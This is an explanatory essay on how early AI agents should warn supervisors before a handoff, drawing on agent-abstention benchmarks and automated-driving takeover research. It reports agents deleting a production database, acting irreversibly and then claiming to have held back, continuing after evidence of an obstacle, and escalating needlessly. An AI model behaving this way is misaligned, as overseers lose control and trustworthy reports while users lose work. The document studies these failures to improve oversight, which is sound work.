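# Teaching AI agents to hand back control with enough warning

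## Why the timing of a handoff is a separate question from whether to hand off

An AI system that works with little supervision will sometimes meet a situation it cannot handle. An automated car may lose the lane markings. A household robot may find two cups where its instruction mentions one. A software agent, a program in which a language model acts through tools such as a command line, may lack a permission it needs. In each case the system can pass control of the task to a person, which is called a *handoff*. For a handoff to work, the system has to recognise that it needs a person and ask while that person can still help. Researchers who study language-model agents have focused mostly on recognition.

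Handoff is easy to confuse with deferral, abstention and escalation. *Deferral* is a system's decision to let a person decide or act in its place. *Abstention* is a system's decision to withhold an answer or action, whether or not anyone takes over. *Escalation* is a working agent's request for a person's decision, information or takeover. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for shared work between people and agents, keeps these steps separate. An agent that finds conflicting evidence declares an abstention, a coordinating program records it and opens an escalation to a suitable person or group, and a handoff takes effect only when the receiving party accepts it. Minutes or hours can pass between those steps. An abstention can also end without a handoff. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes pausing the agent before its next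 action, identifying what is missing, and then asking a clarifying question, running one limited check or handing off, depending on the gap.

Real failures show why recognizing a problem is not enough. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented incidents into twelve overlapping kinds of failure. It classifies 60 as "no timely intervention", meaning that people could see the failure but had no real opportunity to stop the action before it took effect. In 54 of the 60, the agent led the work while the user only delegated, approved or watched. In one of them, a coding agent took roughly nine seconds to delete the production database of the company PocketOS and the backups stored on the same volumes. A separate category covers 42 incidents in which attempts to stop an agent or transfer control did not restore human control. These counts come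 from reports to two public repositories, so they are weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

Timing also matters where the stakes are lower. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on customer-service chats at Alibaba in which human workers could step in for an AI agent. The paper attributes the main advantage of interventions started by people to their earlier timing. Customers were still only moderately annoyed, so workers saw the chat as recoverable and put sustained effort into it. Who or what triggered the escalation seemed to matter less. This inference comes from comparing kinds of escalation, which may differ in more than their timing.

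### The timeline and the on-time condition

A handoff that succeeds runs through these points in order:

warning → person notices → person understands → person acts → repair finished → last useful moment

The *last useful moment* is the latest time at which a given kind of help can still prevent the failure. It depends on the task and on the kind of help, and it does not move because the supervisor is slow. The *lead time* is the time between the warning and the last useful moment. The *takeover time* runs from the request to the person's first deliberate act of control, so it already includes noticing and understanding. That first act seldom finishes the job. A supervisor who has halted a script still has to find out what it did and put it right. A handoff is therefore in time if

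lead time ≥ takeover time + repair time.

Safety engineers outside AI have long worked with this condition. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, set out a similar requirement in guidance on actions plant operators take by hand during a fire. The criteria include enough time to complete the actions before the consequences of the fire occur, and timed demonstrations in which operators perform the actions as fully as possible.

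Takeover time varies between people, and between occasions for the same person. A supervisor may be looking at the right screen or may be in a meeting. Any given lead time therefore provides only a probability that help will come in time. If *T* is the takeover time, including repair, and *F*(*t*) is the share of takeovers for which *T* is at most *t* minutes, then a warning with lead time *ℓ* is early enough with probability *F*(*ℓ*).

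In an invented example, an agent is migrating a company's customer database to a new system and is due to delete the old tables at minute 40. If the copy is faulty, the deletion will destroy the only good version of the data. The agent keeps working after it gives a warning and will delete the tables unless the supervisor stops it, so the last useful moment is minute 40. The supervisor's median takeover time, including repair, is 6 minutes; 40% of takeovers are done within 5 minutes, 95% within 12 and 98% within 15.

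| Warning at minute | Lead time | Chance that help is finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5 minutes | 40% |
| 34 | 6 minutes | 50% |
| 28 | 12 minutes | 95% |
| 25 | 15 minutes | 98% |

A designer who allows six minutes, the typical takeover time, will lose the data in half of the faulty migrations. Moving the warning from minute 35 to minute 28 raises the chance of rescue by 55 percentage points, and moving it another three minutes earlier adds only 3. The warning has to come early enough for the slow takeovers, which can't be seen in an average.

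The deadline at minute 40 depends on the assumption that the agent keeps working. If the agent could stop and wait, doing so any time before the irreversible deletion would be enough to prevent the harm, though the company might be left with a half-finished migration for hours. Lead time becomes decisive when the failure will happen even if the system does nothing more, for example because the car is still moving or another program will run the deletion on schedule.

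### What abstention tests score

Most agent benchmarks score completed tasks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that this gives full credit to an agent that guesses a missing value correctly, while one that pauses to ask may score poorly. Abstention tests correct this by rewarding systems that hold back when they should.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks for language-model agents in 42 simulated software environments. Both tasks in a pair use the same environment and differ in one detail. The agent should act in one version, but in the other it should refuse or ask because of a missing parameter, a contradiction, a broken tool or a similar trigger. In 166 pairs the agent can detect the trigger from the instruction or the list of tools, and in the other 97 the trigger appears only during the work. For tasks that change something, a program searches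 the log for the critical actions and a language model judges the final reply, and the two results have to agree. For tasks that only ask for information, the language model's judgment alone determines the result. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

The 17 models scored between 33.0% and 59.5% on this paired measure, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest. On average, they handled 80.6% of the should-act tasks and 59.1% of the should-abstain tasks correctly. A model that solved the act version of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain correctly on the other version. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

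Liu and colleagues do address one form of delayed recognition. They point out that a verbal correction can't undo an irreversible action. In 2.6% of the runs that called for abstention, 115 in all, the agent carried out the critical action or delivered the output and then claimed to have held back. On one task, seven models cancelled a flight before flagging that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. On tasks where the trigger emerged during the work, 74% of the failures to abstain came after the trigger had appeared in a tool's output, so in most of these failures the agent had the information and carried on.

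These results distinguish holding back before the critical action from speaking up after it, but they don't measure how long before the action the agent gives its warning. Suppose one agent flags a faulty copy at minute 28 of the database migration and another flags it at minute 39. If neither then deletes anything, both rightly pass. If the deletion runs regardless, the supervisor has a 95% chance of saving the data in the first case and very little chance in the second, yet both agents would get the same abstention score. No person takes over in AgentAbstain, so there is no takeover time to compare with the warning.

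The same question applies to robots, whose actions have physical consequences. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboAbstention, which tests vision-language models (models that take in both images and text) as robot planners. It combines 1,250 still images from five robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that the robot should not simply carry out, such as a request for a rubber duck in a scene without one. The instructions fall into eight categories, including missing objects, ambiguous references, physically impossible requests and false premises. A language model classifies each response as acting or abstaining, and the score is the share of abstentions.

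The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions, while Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a planner made for robots, abstained on 16.5%. Across six models, the rate was 41.3% when the named object was absent but only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description, because the planners tended to pick one. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, adding an explicit abstention policy and a few worked examples to the prompt raised the robot planner's rate from 18.2% to 93.6%. That gain is hard to interpret because every instruction in the set calls for abstention. A planner that refused everything would score 100%, and the test doesn't measure how many sound instructions the improved planner would reject.

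RoboAbstention provides no evidence about delayed recognition because the planner receives one image and gives one answer, so it cannot recognize a problem late. Yeke and colleagues say their test leaves out changes over time and long interactions, among other things. HiL-Bench, which tests whether agents ask for help when a task's specification is incomplete, is a similar kind of test.

A newer benchmark does measure time. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) obstructed solvable software-repair tasks in twelve ways, such as making the source folder read-only. In each run, they marked the point at which the agent's tool results were enough to show that the obstacle existed. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, agents across eight models reached that point after an average of 7.5 steps, then made another 38.9 tool calls. In 34.0% of these runs, they continued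 until they reached the step limit, normally 80. Giving the agents a tool for escalating to a human, with instructions for using it, reduced that share to 6.7% and the average number of tool calls after the marked point to 17.5.

This comes closer to measuring timing, but it covers only the delay between the agent having sufficient evidence and requesting help. The run ends when the agent files its ticket, and nobody has to read the ticket before a deadline. An agent can therefore score perfectly and still escalate too late. If the evidence of a faulty copy becomes sufficient only at minute 38, an agent that escalates immediately leaves the supervisor two minutes. In that case, the agent would have to act on weaker evidence to give a useful warning.

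In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM (2025) had already asked how a system can escalate a decision so that a human has enough time to interpret the information and act. They listed this as an open challenge and pointed to research on communication between humans and agents, but offered no method. They also suggested that agents should keep control of highly time-constrained local decisions, such as evasive manoeuvres. The on-time condition gives a reason for this, since a handoff cannot help when the takeover time is longer than any achievable lead time.

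### Why warning at once is no solution

Warning at the start of every run is the simplest remedy for late warnings, but it causes too many false alarms. In the database example, a warning at minute 0 gives 40 minutes of lead time, far more than the supervisor needs in 98% of cases. But the *false-alarm rate*, the share of runs that would have succeeded in which the agent raises a warning, is 100%. If five migrations in a hundred were faulty, the supervisor would answer a hundred warnings, ninety-five of them unnecessary. At six minutes each, that makes ten hours of work. Even the other five warnings might not help, because at minute 0 nothing has gone wrong yet and the supervisor has nothing to diagnose. The supervisor would have to watch the whole migration, which is the work the agent was meant to take over.

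Frequent alarms also change how people respond. Wang and colleagues warn that people can come to approve requests without examining them. A supervisor who has dismissed ninety-five warnings will probably take longer over the next one or miss the fault in it. The takeover times in the table would then no longer hold, and the extra lead time would help less than it seems to.

Asking too early can also spoil work that would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues included temporary faults, such as a working environment that fails twice and then recovers. With the escalation tool available, ten runs with this fault ended in a request for help and an empty patch. Nine of the ten came from one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, whose repair success on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. The numbers are small, but one more retry would have shown that the agent didn't need help. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian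 saw a similar problem in a preliminary test of 144 scenarios. Their guard blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions, but usability was 75–92% on scenarios where the agent had authorisation. They found that designers can tune this trade-off between safety and usability.

As a run goes on, evidence about it builds up but the lead time shrinks, so waiting makes false alarms rarer and late warnings more common. In the database example, a designer who wants a 95% chance of rescue can wait until minute 28 at the latest, and that limit depends entirely on how long the supervisor takes.

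## Measuring how long drivers need to take over

Researchers have studied takeover time most closely in automated cars. In *conditionally automated* driving, the car drives itself under certain conditions, such as on a motorway in good weather. The driver may read or watch a film but has to take over at the car's request. The *time budget* is the time between that request and the moment the car reaches something it can't handle, such as a crashed vehicle in its lane or the end of the lane markings.

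### Two ways to stop the clock

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and plays a game or reads while the automation drives. After some minutes, a tone and a message signal the driver to take over. The simulator records the steering angle and pedal positions, and the researchers measure the time from the tone until the driver is in control.

Researchers disagree about when to stop timing a takeover. Some stop at the first visible sign that the driver is physically ready, usually hands back on the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate steering or braking. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) chose the second definition in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles. Drivers return their hands to the wheel largely by reflex, which takes about as long in one situation as in another, but they steer or brake deliberately only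 after they have begun to work out what is going on. An input usually counts as deliberate if the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10% of its travel. Many later studies took these thresholds from *Take over!*, a 2013 simulator experiment by Gold, Damböck and colleagues.

The choice of which action marks the takeover can change the measured time by about two seconds. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, tested drivers in a real car on a test track, with a hidden driver in the back seat playing the part of the automation. After the request to take over, people took 0.8 seconds on average to glance at the display and 2.7 seconds to put a hand on the wheel. They looked at the road ahead after about three seconds, so a driver with a hand on the wheel may not have looked at the road yet. They switched the automation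 off after 4.4 to 5.0 seconds, by holding down two buttons on the wheel.

A driver can cross one of these thresholds without dealing with the problem. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) mentions an earlier study by the same researchers in which some drivers pressed the brake, which counts as taking over under the 10% rule, but then did nothing more to prevent the collision.

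### What the average of 2.72 seconds describes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, reports mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. It covers 129 studies and 4,556 participants. Liang and colleagues cite these times and describe the data as 520 takeover cases, but each of the 520 data points is the mean or median time for one experimental condition, not a single takeover.

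The 2.72-second figure is an average of group averages, in which a group of 20 drivers counts as much as a group of 100. The range runs from the fastest group's average to the slowest group's, and individual drivers varied more widely. In the slowest condition, drivers saw a 60-second countdown and took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. The 2.72-second average is also somewhat too low, because the studies left out participants who never reacted.

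Takeover times are right-skewed: most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a minority take much longer. No one can respond in less than a few tenths of a second, while there is no such limit at the slow end. A budget based on the mean therefore fails a large share of drivers. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84. Suppose their times follow a lognormal distribution, the right-skewed curve that Pipkorn and colleagues fitted to their own drivers. With mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the spread parameter σ and the median are

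σ² = ln(1 + (*s*/*m*)²), median = *m* · e^(−σ²/2).

This gives σ ≈ 0.41 and a median of 4.0 seconds. If the car gave these drivers exactly the mean time, 42% of them would run out of time before their first deliberate input. One in twenty would need more than 7.8 seconds, and one in a hundred more than 10.3.

The tail of real takeover times may be worse than a smooth curve implies, because the slowest drivers are often delayed by something that didn't affect the others. Three people in the test-track experiment took unusually long to switch off the automation. Two pressed the buttons too briefly or missed them. The third had to take both feet off the seat and put down the phone and notebook she was using before she could drive.

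Zhang and colleagues state that collision risk depends on such outliers and that nobody should use their meta-analysis to set safe time budgets. The 2.72-second average has nevertheless become a rule of thumb. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes it as the minimum time a driver generally needs to regain control safely, although many drivers are slower. The cars tested in that paper gave much less warning than that. In situations beyond their limits, one car warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and another 0.47 seconds.

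### Drivers with more time take longer

Takeover time depends on the situation as well as the driver. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which isolates the effect of a single change.

| Change in the experiment | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
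| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| Visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

The rows on closed eyes, traffic and anticipation are each based on five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

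Measured takeover times are hard to use because they depend on the time budget. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take over, so experiments with a long budget measure how long people choose to take, rather than how fast they can respond, as experiments with a short budget do. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over with no emergency ahead, either after monitoring the system or while reading a newspaper. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and reading made them longer and more variable. The researchers advise designers to plan for this whole range and not only for the average (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017). In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report that median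 times are 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on what the driver is doing.

Practice shortens unhurried takeovers too. In *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023) had 20 people drive a route through rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area, again with a person secretly standing in for the automation. Takeover times fell as the drivers gained experience, and the researchers concluded that drivers need several takeovers before they can take over with ease.

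It is less clear that a longer budget always slows people down. An earlier review, cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, estimated that each extra second of budget adds 0.27 seconds to takeover time. Pipkorn and colleagues made the request either 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach an obstacle. Under that estimate, the group warned earlier should have taken about 2.4 seconds longer. The estimated difference in the time to switch off the automation was only 0.6 seconds, and the data were compatible with anything from −0.6 to 1.8 seconds. But both groups saw the same six-second countdown on the display, and they may have responded to that rather than to the real deadline.

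### How long driving stays poor after the takeover

Estimates of how long drivers need to steady the car after their first deliberate input vary widely.

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) gives the longest of the well-known estimates, and suggests 40 seconds as a comfortable transition time. It analysed 37 drivers on a simulated motorway. The automation switched itself off either every six minutes or whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. Drivers made few steering corrections for about the first ten seconds afterwards, then overcorrected for another 10 to 15 seconds. Their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. Drivers steered better when the automation switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because they had looked away.

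Gruden and colleagues found a much shorter time in 704 takeovers on simulated city roads. Steering became steady eight seconds after the takeover, and speed after eight to ten. They counted a measure as settled once it no longer differed from any later interval. The last interval began only 12 seconds after the takeover, so their method could not have detected a slow improvement like the one on the simulated motorway. Drivers' bodies took longer to settle than their driving. Heart rate took about ten seconds, and skin conductance, a sign of stress, had not settled by the end of the measurements.

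Other studies vary just as much. Gruden and colleagues cite three experiments in which drivers said "stable" once they felt in full control, after 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds on average. In another experiment they cite, about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes. Rydström and colleagues found after-effects close to negligible in the Bay Area traffic, but those takeovers were unhurried and took place in congestion.

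Some of this disagreement arises because the studies define recovery differently. Every driver on Pipkorn and colleagues' test track, including those warned nine seconds ahead, steered round the obstacle long before 40 seconds had passed. But a driver who hasn't fully settled can avoid one obstacle and may still handle a second one badly. The recovery time a designer should allow therefore depends on whether the driver only has to get past the immediate hazard or also has to be ready for the next one.

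### Adding a buffer to the takeover time

The *takeover buffer* is the time a designer adds so that the driver can steady the car and avoid the hazard. Liang and colleagues write the relation as

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.

Their review collected experiments that tested fixed budgets and recommended one. Where the table lists several takeover times, they are means in the same order as the budgets.

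| Budgets tested (s) | Takeover time (s) | Speed (km/h) | Recommended budget (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | not reported | 72 | 5 |
| 4, 7 | about 1.5 to 3.5 | 130 | 7 |
| 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 | 97 | 7 |
| 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | 120 | 7 or more |
| 7 | 1.91 to 4.28 | 120 | more than 7 |
| 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 | 72 | 7.5 |
| 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | 110 | 8 |
| 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | 64 | 8 or more |
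| 10 | 1.4 to 6.7 (median 3.5) | 100 | 10 |
| 3, 6, 10, 15, 30, 60 | about 2.0 to 3.0 | not reported | 10 |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 60 | 15 |

Leaving out the experiment without takeover times, Liang and colleagues found a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a mean buffer of 6.00. The average recommended budget is then

2.65 + 6.00 = 8.65 seconds,

and more than two thirds of it is buffer. At 100 km/h a car covers 240 metres in that time, so it would have to recognise the problem from at least that far away.

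The six-second buffer is probably too small, because in eight of the eleven experiments the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. An experiment that compares only four seconds with seven can't show whether twelve would be better than seven.

The calculation also starts from average takeover times, so the six-second buffer has to cover slow responses as well as the manoeuvre. Adding it to the older readers' mean of 4.33 seconds gives a budget of 10.33 seconds. By the lognormal estimate, a typical driver in that group would have more than six seconds left after taking over, but one in twenty would have 2.5 seconds or less, and one in a hundred would have almost no time.

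The most common time budget in this research is seven seconds, which looks short for many drivers. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, drivers given five or seven seconds to take over steered later than people who had been driving manually, and their accelerations were two to three times as high. Some left their lane. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten seconds on the road.

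### Whether a budget can be too long

In their review, Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows past the takeover time and then slowly declining. If the request comes very early, the driver may see nothing wrong on the road, assume it is a false alarm and ignore it. Other drivers may acknowledge the request and go back to their phones. Very long budgets also make takeovers slow and tiresome.

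No one has measured the whole curve. The review presents it as a qualitative relationship and describes the experiments needed to test it. The rising half of the curve has good support, but the evidence for the decline concerns attention, comfort and efficiency more than safety. The study that tested time budgets of up to 60 seconds recommended 10 seconds because that was both safe and efficient. In another study, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

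In Pipkorn and colleagues' study, drivers warned 18 seconds ahead took longer to give the road their full attention than drivers warned nine seconds ahead. On average, they stopped looking away from it 9.3 seconds after the request, compared with 5.7 seconds for the other group. That fits the worry about attention, but the drivers warned earlier also passed the obstacle more smoothly, with a peak sideways acceleration about 40% lower. With warnings of up to 18 seconds, at least on a test track, drivers made good use of the extra time even though they spent part of it looking elsewhere.

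Long budgets may do more harm with repetition. Most experiments give each driver only a few requests, all genuine, so drivers have little chance to learn to ignore them. Drivers who get early requests every day, most for no visible reason, could well behave differently. The safety case against long budgets is therefore plausible but largely untested.

### Fitting the budget to the driver

Because takeover time varies so much, a car could give each driver a different time budget. An *adaptive time budget* is the takeover time the car predicts for this driver in this situation, plus a buffer. Liang and colleagues tried to find the right buffer in a 2025 experiment.

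Fifty-seven drivers, 33 men and 24 women, took part in a fixed-base simulator in Delft. Each driver took over nine times at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway and had to change lanes to get round a crash ahead. The nine runs combined three levels of traffic with three versions of a memory task. The request to take over always came seven seconds before the car would reach the crash. After each run, drivers rated their own performance and the risk, and said how much more or less time they would have liked.

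Nobody crashed. Heavier traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and smaller safety margins, and drivers felt less satisfied and more at risk. The results were best when five to six seconds remained after the driver took over, and manoeuvres completed in less than a second looked rushed. Most drivers wanted more than seven seconds. Their preferred budget rose with the median takeover time, roughly as

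preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds.

Someone who took two seconds to take over would on this formula want 7.9, and someone who took five would want 10.4.

The result about buffers is weaker than it looks because the budget was always seven seconds, so the buffer was whatever time the driver hadn't used. A driver had six seconds left only by taking over within one second. The experiment therefore shows that takeovers went better when drivers responded quickly. It can't show that a longer buffer would help slow drivers, because no slow driver was given one, and it didn't test buffers longer than seven seconds.

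Liang and colleagues derived a simple rule from the drivers' stated preferences. If the takeover time is three seconds or less, the car adds 6.35 seconds, and otherwise it adds 5.30. The rule's average error in matching what drivers said they wanted was 13% smaller than that of a fixed seven seconds. But the two added times are medians of the same drivers' preferences, so some of that advantage comes from testing the rule on the data used to set it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that drivers never experienced an adaptive budget.

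The rule also gives some slower drivers less time. A driver with a takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds in total, but one with a takeover time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. Drivers with takeover times between 3.0 and about 4.05 seconds all get less than 9.35 seconds. A designer could easily fix this. Predicting the takeover time before the request goes out is harder, because the slowest drivers most need a correct prediction. A camera might detect feet on the seat, but it can't predict that someone will miss a button.

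### From measurements to a required lead time

To set a required lead time from data like these, a designer has to decide which task to measure, which people to test and which percentile to plan for.

Tests should use the task the person will face, including the activity the handoff interrupts and the repair that follows it. Clearing one obstacle on an empty motorway takes less time than merging into heavy traffic, and takeover times measured in drivers don't apply to people supervising software agents. The setting matters too. Four vehicle manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers, with mean times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the mostly simulator-based figure of 2.72 seconds. Other differences between the two sets of data may contribute to the gap, but it is still a good reason to test in real conditions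 where that is safe.

The test group should resemble future users, including the slow and inexperienced ones. Pipkorn and colleagues tested employees of Volvo Cars, who may differ from ordinary drivers. Most of the studies in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis had participants go through more than one condition, but first takeovers take about a second longer than second ones, so a designer who expects rare handoffs should use each participant's first attempt. If the system allows drivers to hold a phone, participants should hold one during the test.

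For every run, the designer then records the total time from the request to the end of the repair. Someone who never responds stays in the data as "longer than the test lasted". A mean can't include such a person, but a percentile can. With *F*(*t*) again the share finished within *t*, the required lead time for a success rate *q* is the value of *ℓ* at which

*F*(*ℓ*) = *q*.

For *q* = 95%, this is the 95th percentile of the totals. Adding the mean takeover time to the mean repair time would give too little warning, and adding the two 95th percentiles would usually give too much, because people who are slow to take over aren't always slow to repair. If the law sets a longer minimum warning time, that minimum applies instead.

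High percentiles need many people. Suppose a designer tests *n* randomly chosen drivers, once each, and adopts the slowest total as the lead time. The chance that it is long enough for at least a share *q* of all drivers is

1 − *q*^*n*.

With 20 drivers, a common sample size in this research, there is only a 64% chance that the slowest driver's takeover time is long enough for 95% of the population. To be 95% sure, the designer needs 59 drivers, or 299 to cover 99% of the population. Repeated runs by the same person don't count as extra drivers.

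The right percentile depends on what happens when the driver doesn't respond in time. If the car can stop itself safely, the 95th percentile may be enough, since the remaining cases end in an inconvenient halt. If it can't, every late response may end in a crash. Zhang and colleagues mention takeover times beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep. By the same formula, an experiment would need about 300,000 drivers to establish a lead time for that level, and even then a sleeping driver might not respond to the warning.

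## Measuring how long supervisors of software agents and remote machines need

Drivers can take over a car in seconds, but supervisors of software agents need minutes and sometimes hours. A driver is already at the controls and can see most of what matters through the windscreen. A supervisor may be in a meeting, busy in another window or asleep when the request arrives, and must then read a log of the agent's work, which takes longer than looking at the road. If an agent asks a question at 17:55 and its supervisor comes back at nine the next morning, the wait is over fifteen hours, even if the supervisor then answers immediately.

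Agents already work alone for long enough to make this likely. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five research agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before producing a first draft, and none asked for permission. The human set an access key, opened the terminal and did nothing else during the runs.

For a supervisor who is away from the controls, the takeover time has four parts:

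takeover time = noticing + queueing + rebuilding + deciding.

*Noticing* lasts until the person sees the request. *Queueing* is the time the request waits while the person deals with other requests. *Rebuilding* means working out what the agent was doing, what it has changed and why it stopped. *Deciding* ends with the first deliberate act of control. Separating these parts is useful because they have different remedies. For example, a louder alert shortens noticing but doesn't shorten queueing for a supervisor who has six other questions open.

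### How long agents run before anyone steps in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The researchers timed turns, which run from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly.

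People who had used the agent for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by their 750th session. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

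In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude also stopped to ask for clarification, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to get diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%), to get missing credentials or access (12%) and to get approval before acting (11%). Claude itself sorted the stops into these groups, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

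None of this measures how long people take to respond. Turn length is measured only until Claude stops, so a turn that ends in a question has the same length whether the user answers in five seconds or leaves it overnight. The interruption rate measures how often people stepped in, but not how long after the trouble began.

The length of a turn gives some indication of how soon the user will notice that the agent has stopped. After 45 seconds the user is probably still at the screen, and after 45 minutes probably not. *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code use in spring 2026 by the software-analytics company Jellyfish Research, is consistent with this. People were active for 30% of the time or less in 9% of the turns below the 90th percentile of length, and in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, which lasted about an hour and a half or more.

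In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used data from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to add up how long agents were active each day. They excluded every gap of more than 30 minutes, because such gaps mostly occur while Codex is waiting for its user. This makes sense for measuring agent activity, but it leaves out the slowest human responses, which designers of handoffs most need to know about.

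### Noticing that an agent is waiting

Interviews suggest that people often overlook requests even when they are at their desks. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. The developers missed errors and requests for clarification most consistently, although these needed immediate attention. They looked for a stopped spinner or clicked from session to session, and occasionally found an agent whose question no one had answered.

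Watching a single agent doesn't solve the problem. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily, mostly for runs lasting between 15 seconds and several minutes. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. They couldn't tell when to come back, because a run might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". One often missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

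A better display can help supervisors notice when agents need them. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that marks agents in need of attention, along with tools for planning and logging. Sixteen developers each coded for 20 minutes with this system and 20 minutes without it. On a seven-point scale, their rating of how well they noticed that agents had finished or needed them was 3.63 without the system and 6.19 with it. Their rating of how well their interventions redirected the agents changed little, from 3.94 to 4.13. The developers were at their screens throughout, so the experiment didn't test the dashboard with someone who had left the room.

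*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives a simple model for people who come and go. It divides time into periods and assumes that the person is available in each with probability *a*, independently of the others. The average wait for an answer is then 1/*a* periods. If periods last 15 minutes and *a* is 0.25, the average wait is an hour. However, the chance that the person has not yet been available after *k* periods is 0.75^*k*, which takes eleven periods to fall below 5%. A designer who wants 95% of requests answered therefore has to allow two and three quarter hours.

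Wang, Liu and Wang acknowledge that real absences come in blocks. People check in for a session, answer several questions and leave again, so an agent that asks just after a session ends may wait much longer than the model predicts.

### Rebuilding an understanding and deciding

Psychologists who study interruptions call the time a person needs to resume an earlier task the *resumption lag*. Pu and colleagues argue that agents complicate the usual pattern of leaving one task, doing another and returning. An agent may finish, stall or ask for input at any moment, so the person has to keep track of two things at once. An agent's supervisor also returns to code that has changed since they left it, unlike a programmer who was only interrupted.

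This seems to be hard even for people who know the work well. Before the ParallelPilot experiment, 11 of the 16 developers reported spending effort reconstructing agents' progress, and 15 had difficulty reconstructing their decisions. One developer interviewed earlier returned to a first window after working in another and could no longer remember or find what they had told the agent to do there. In a 2025 study of 200 employees at a US technology company, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, running several threads of work with AI meant continually switching attention and frequently checking the output. These reports of difficulty don't show how many minutes the rebuilding takes.

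Some studies have timed people who were already paying attention. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people spent 23.9 seconds intervening in a web agent's work in one condition and 13.8 seconds in another. *Is That Clear?* (2026) timed how long people reviewed a language model's response before evaluating it. The mean was 80.7 seconds (SD 60.4). For people who had first answered clarifying questions from the model, it was 55.0 seconds (SD 29.3).

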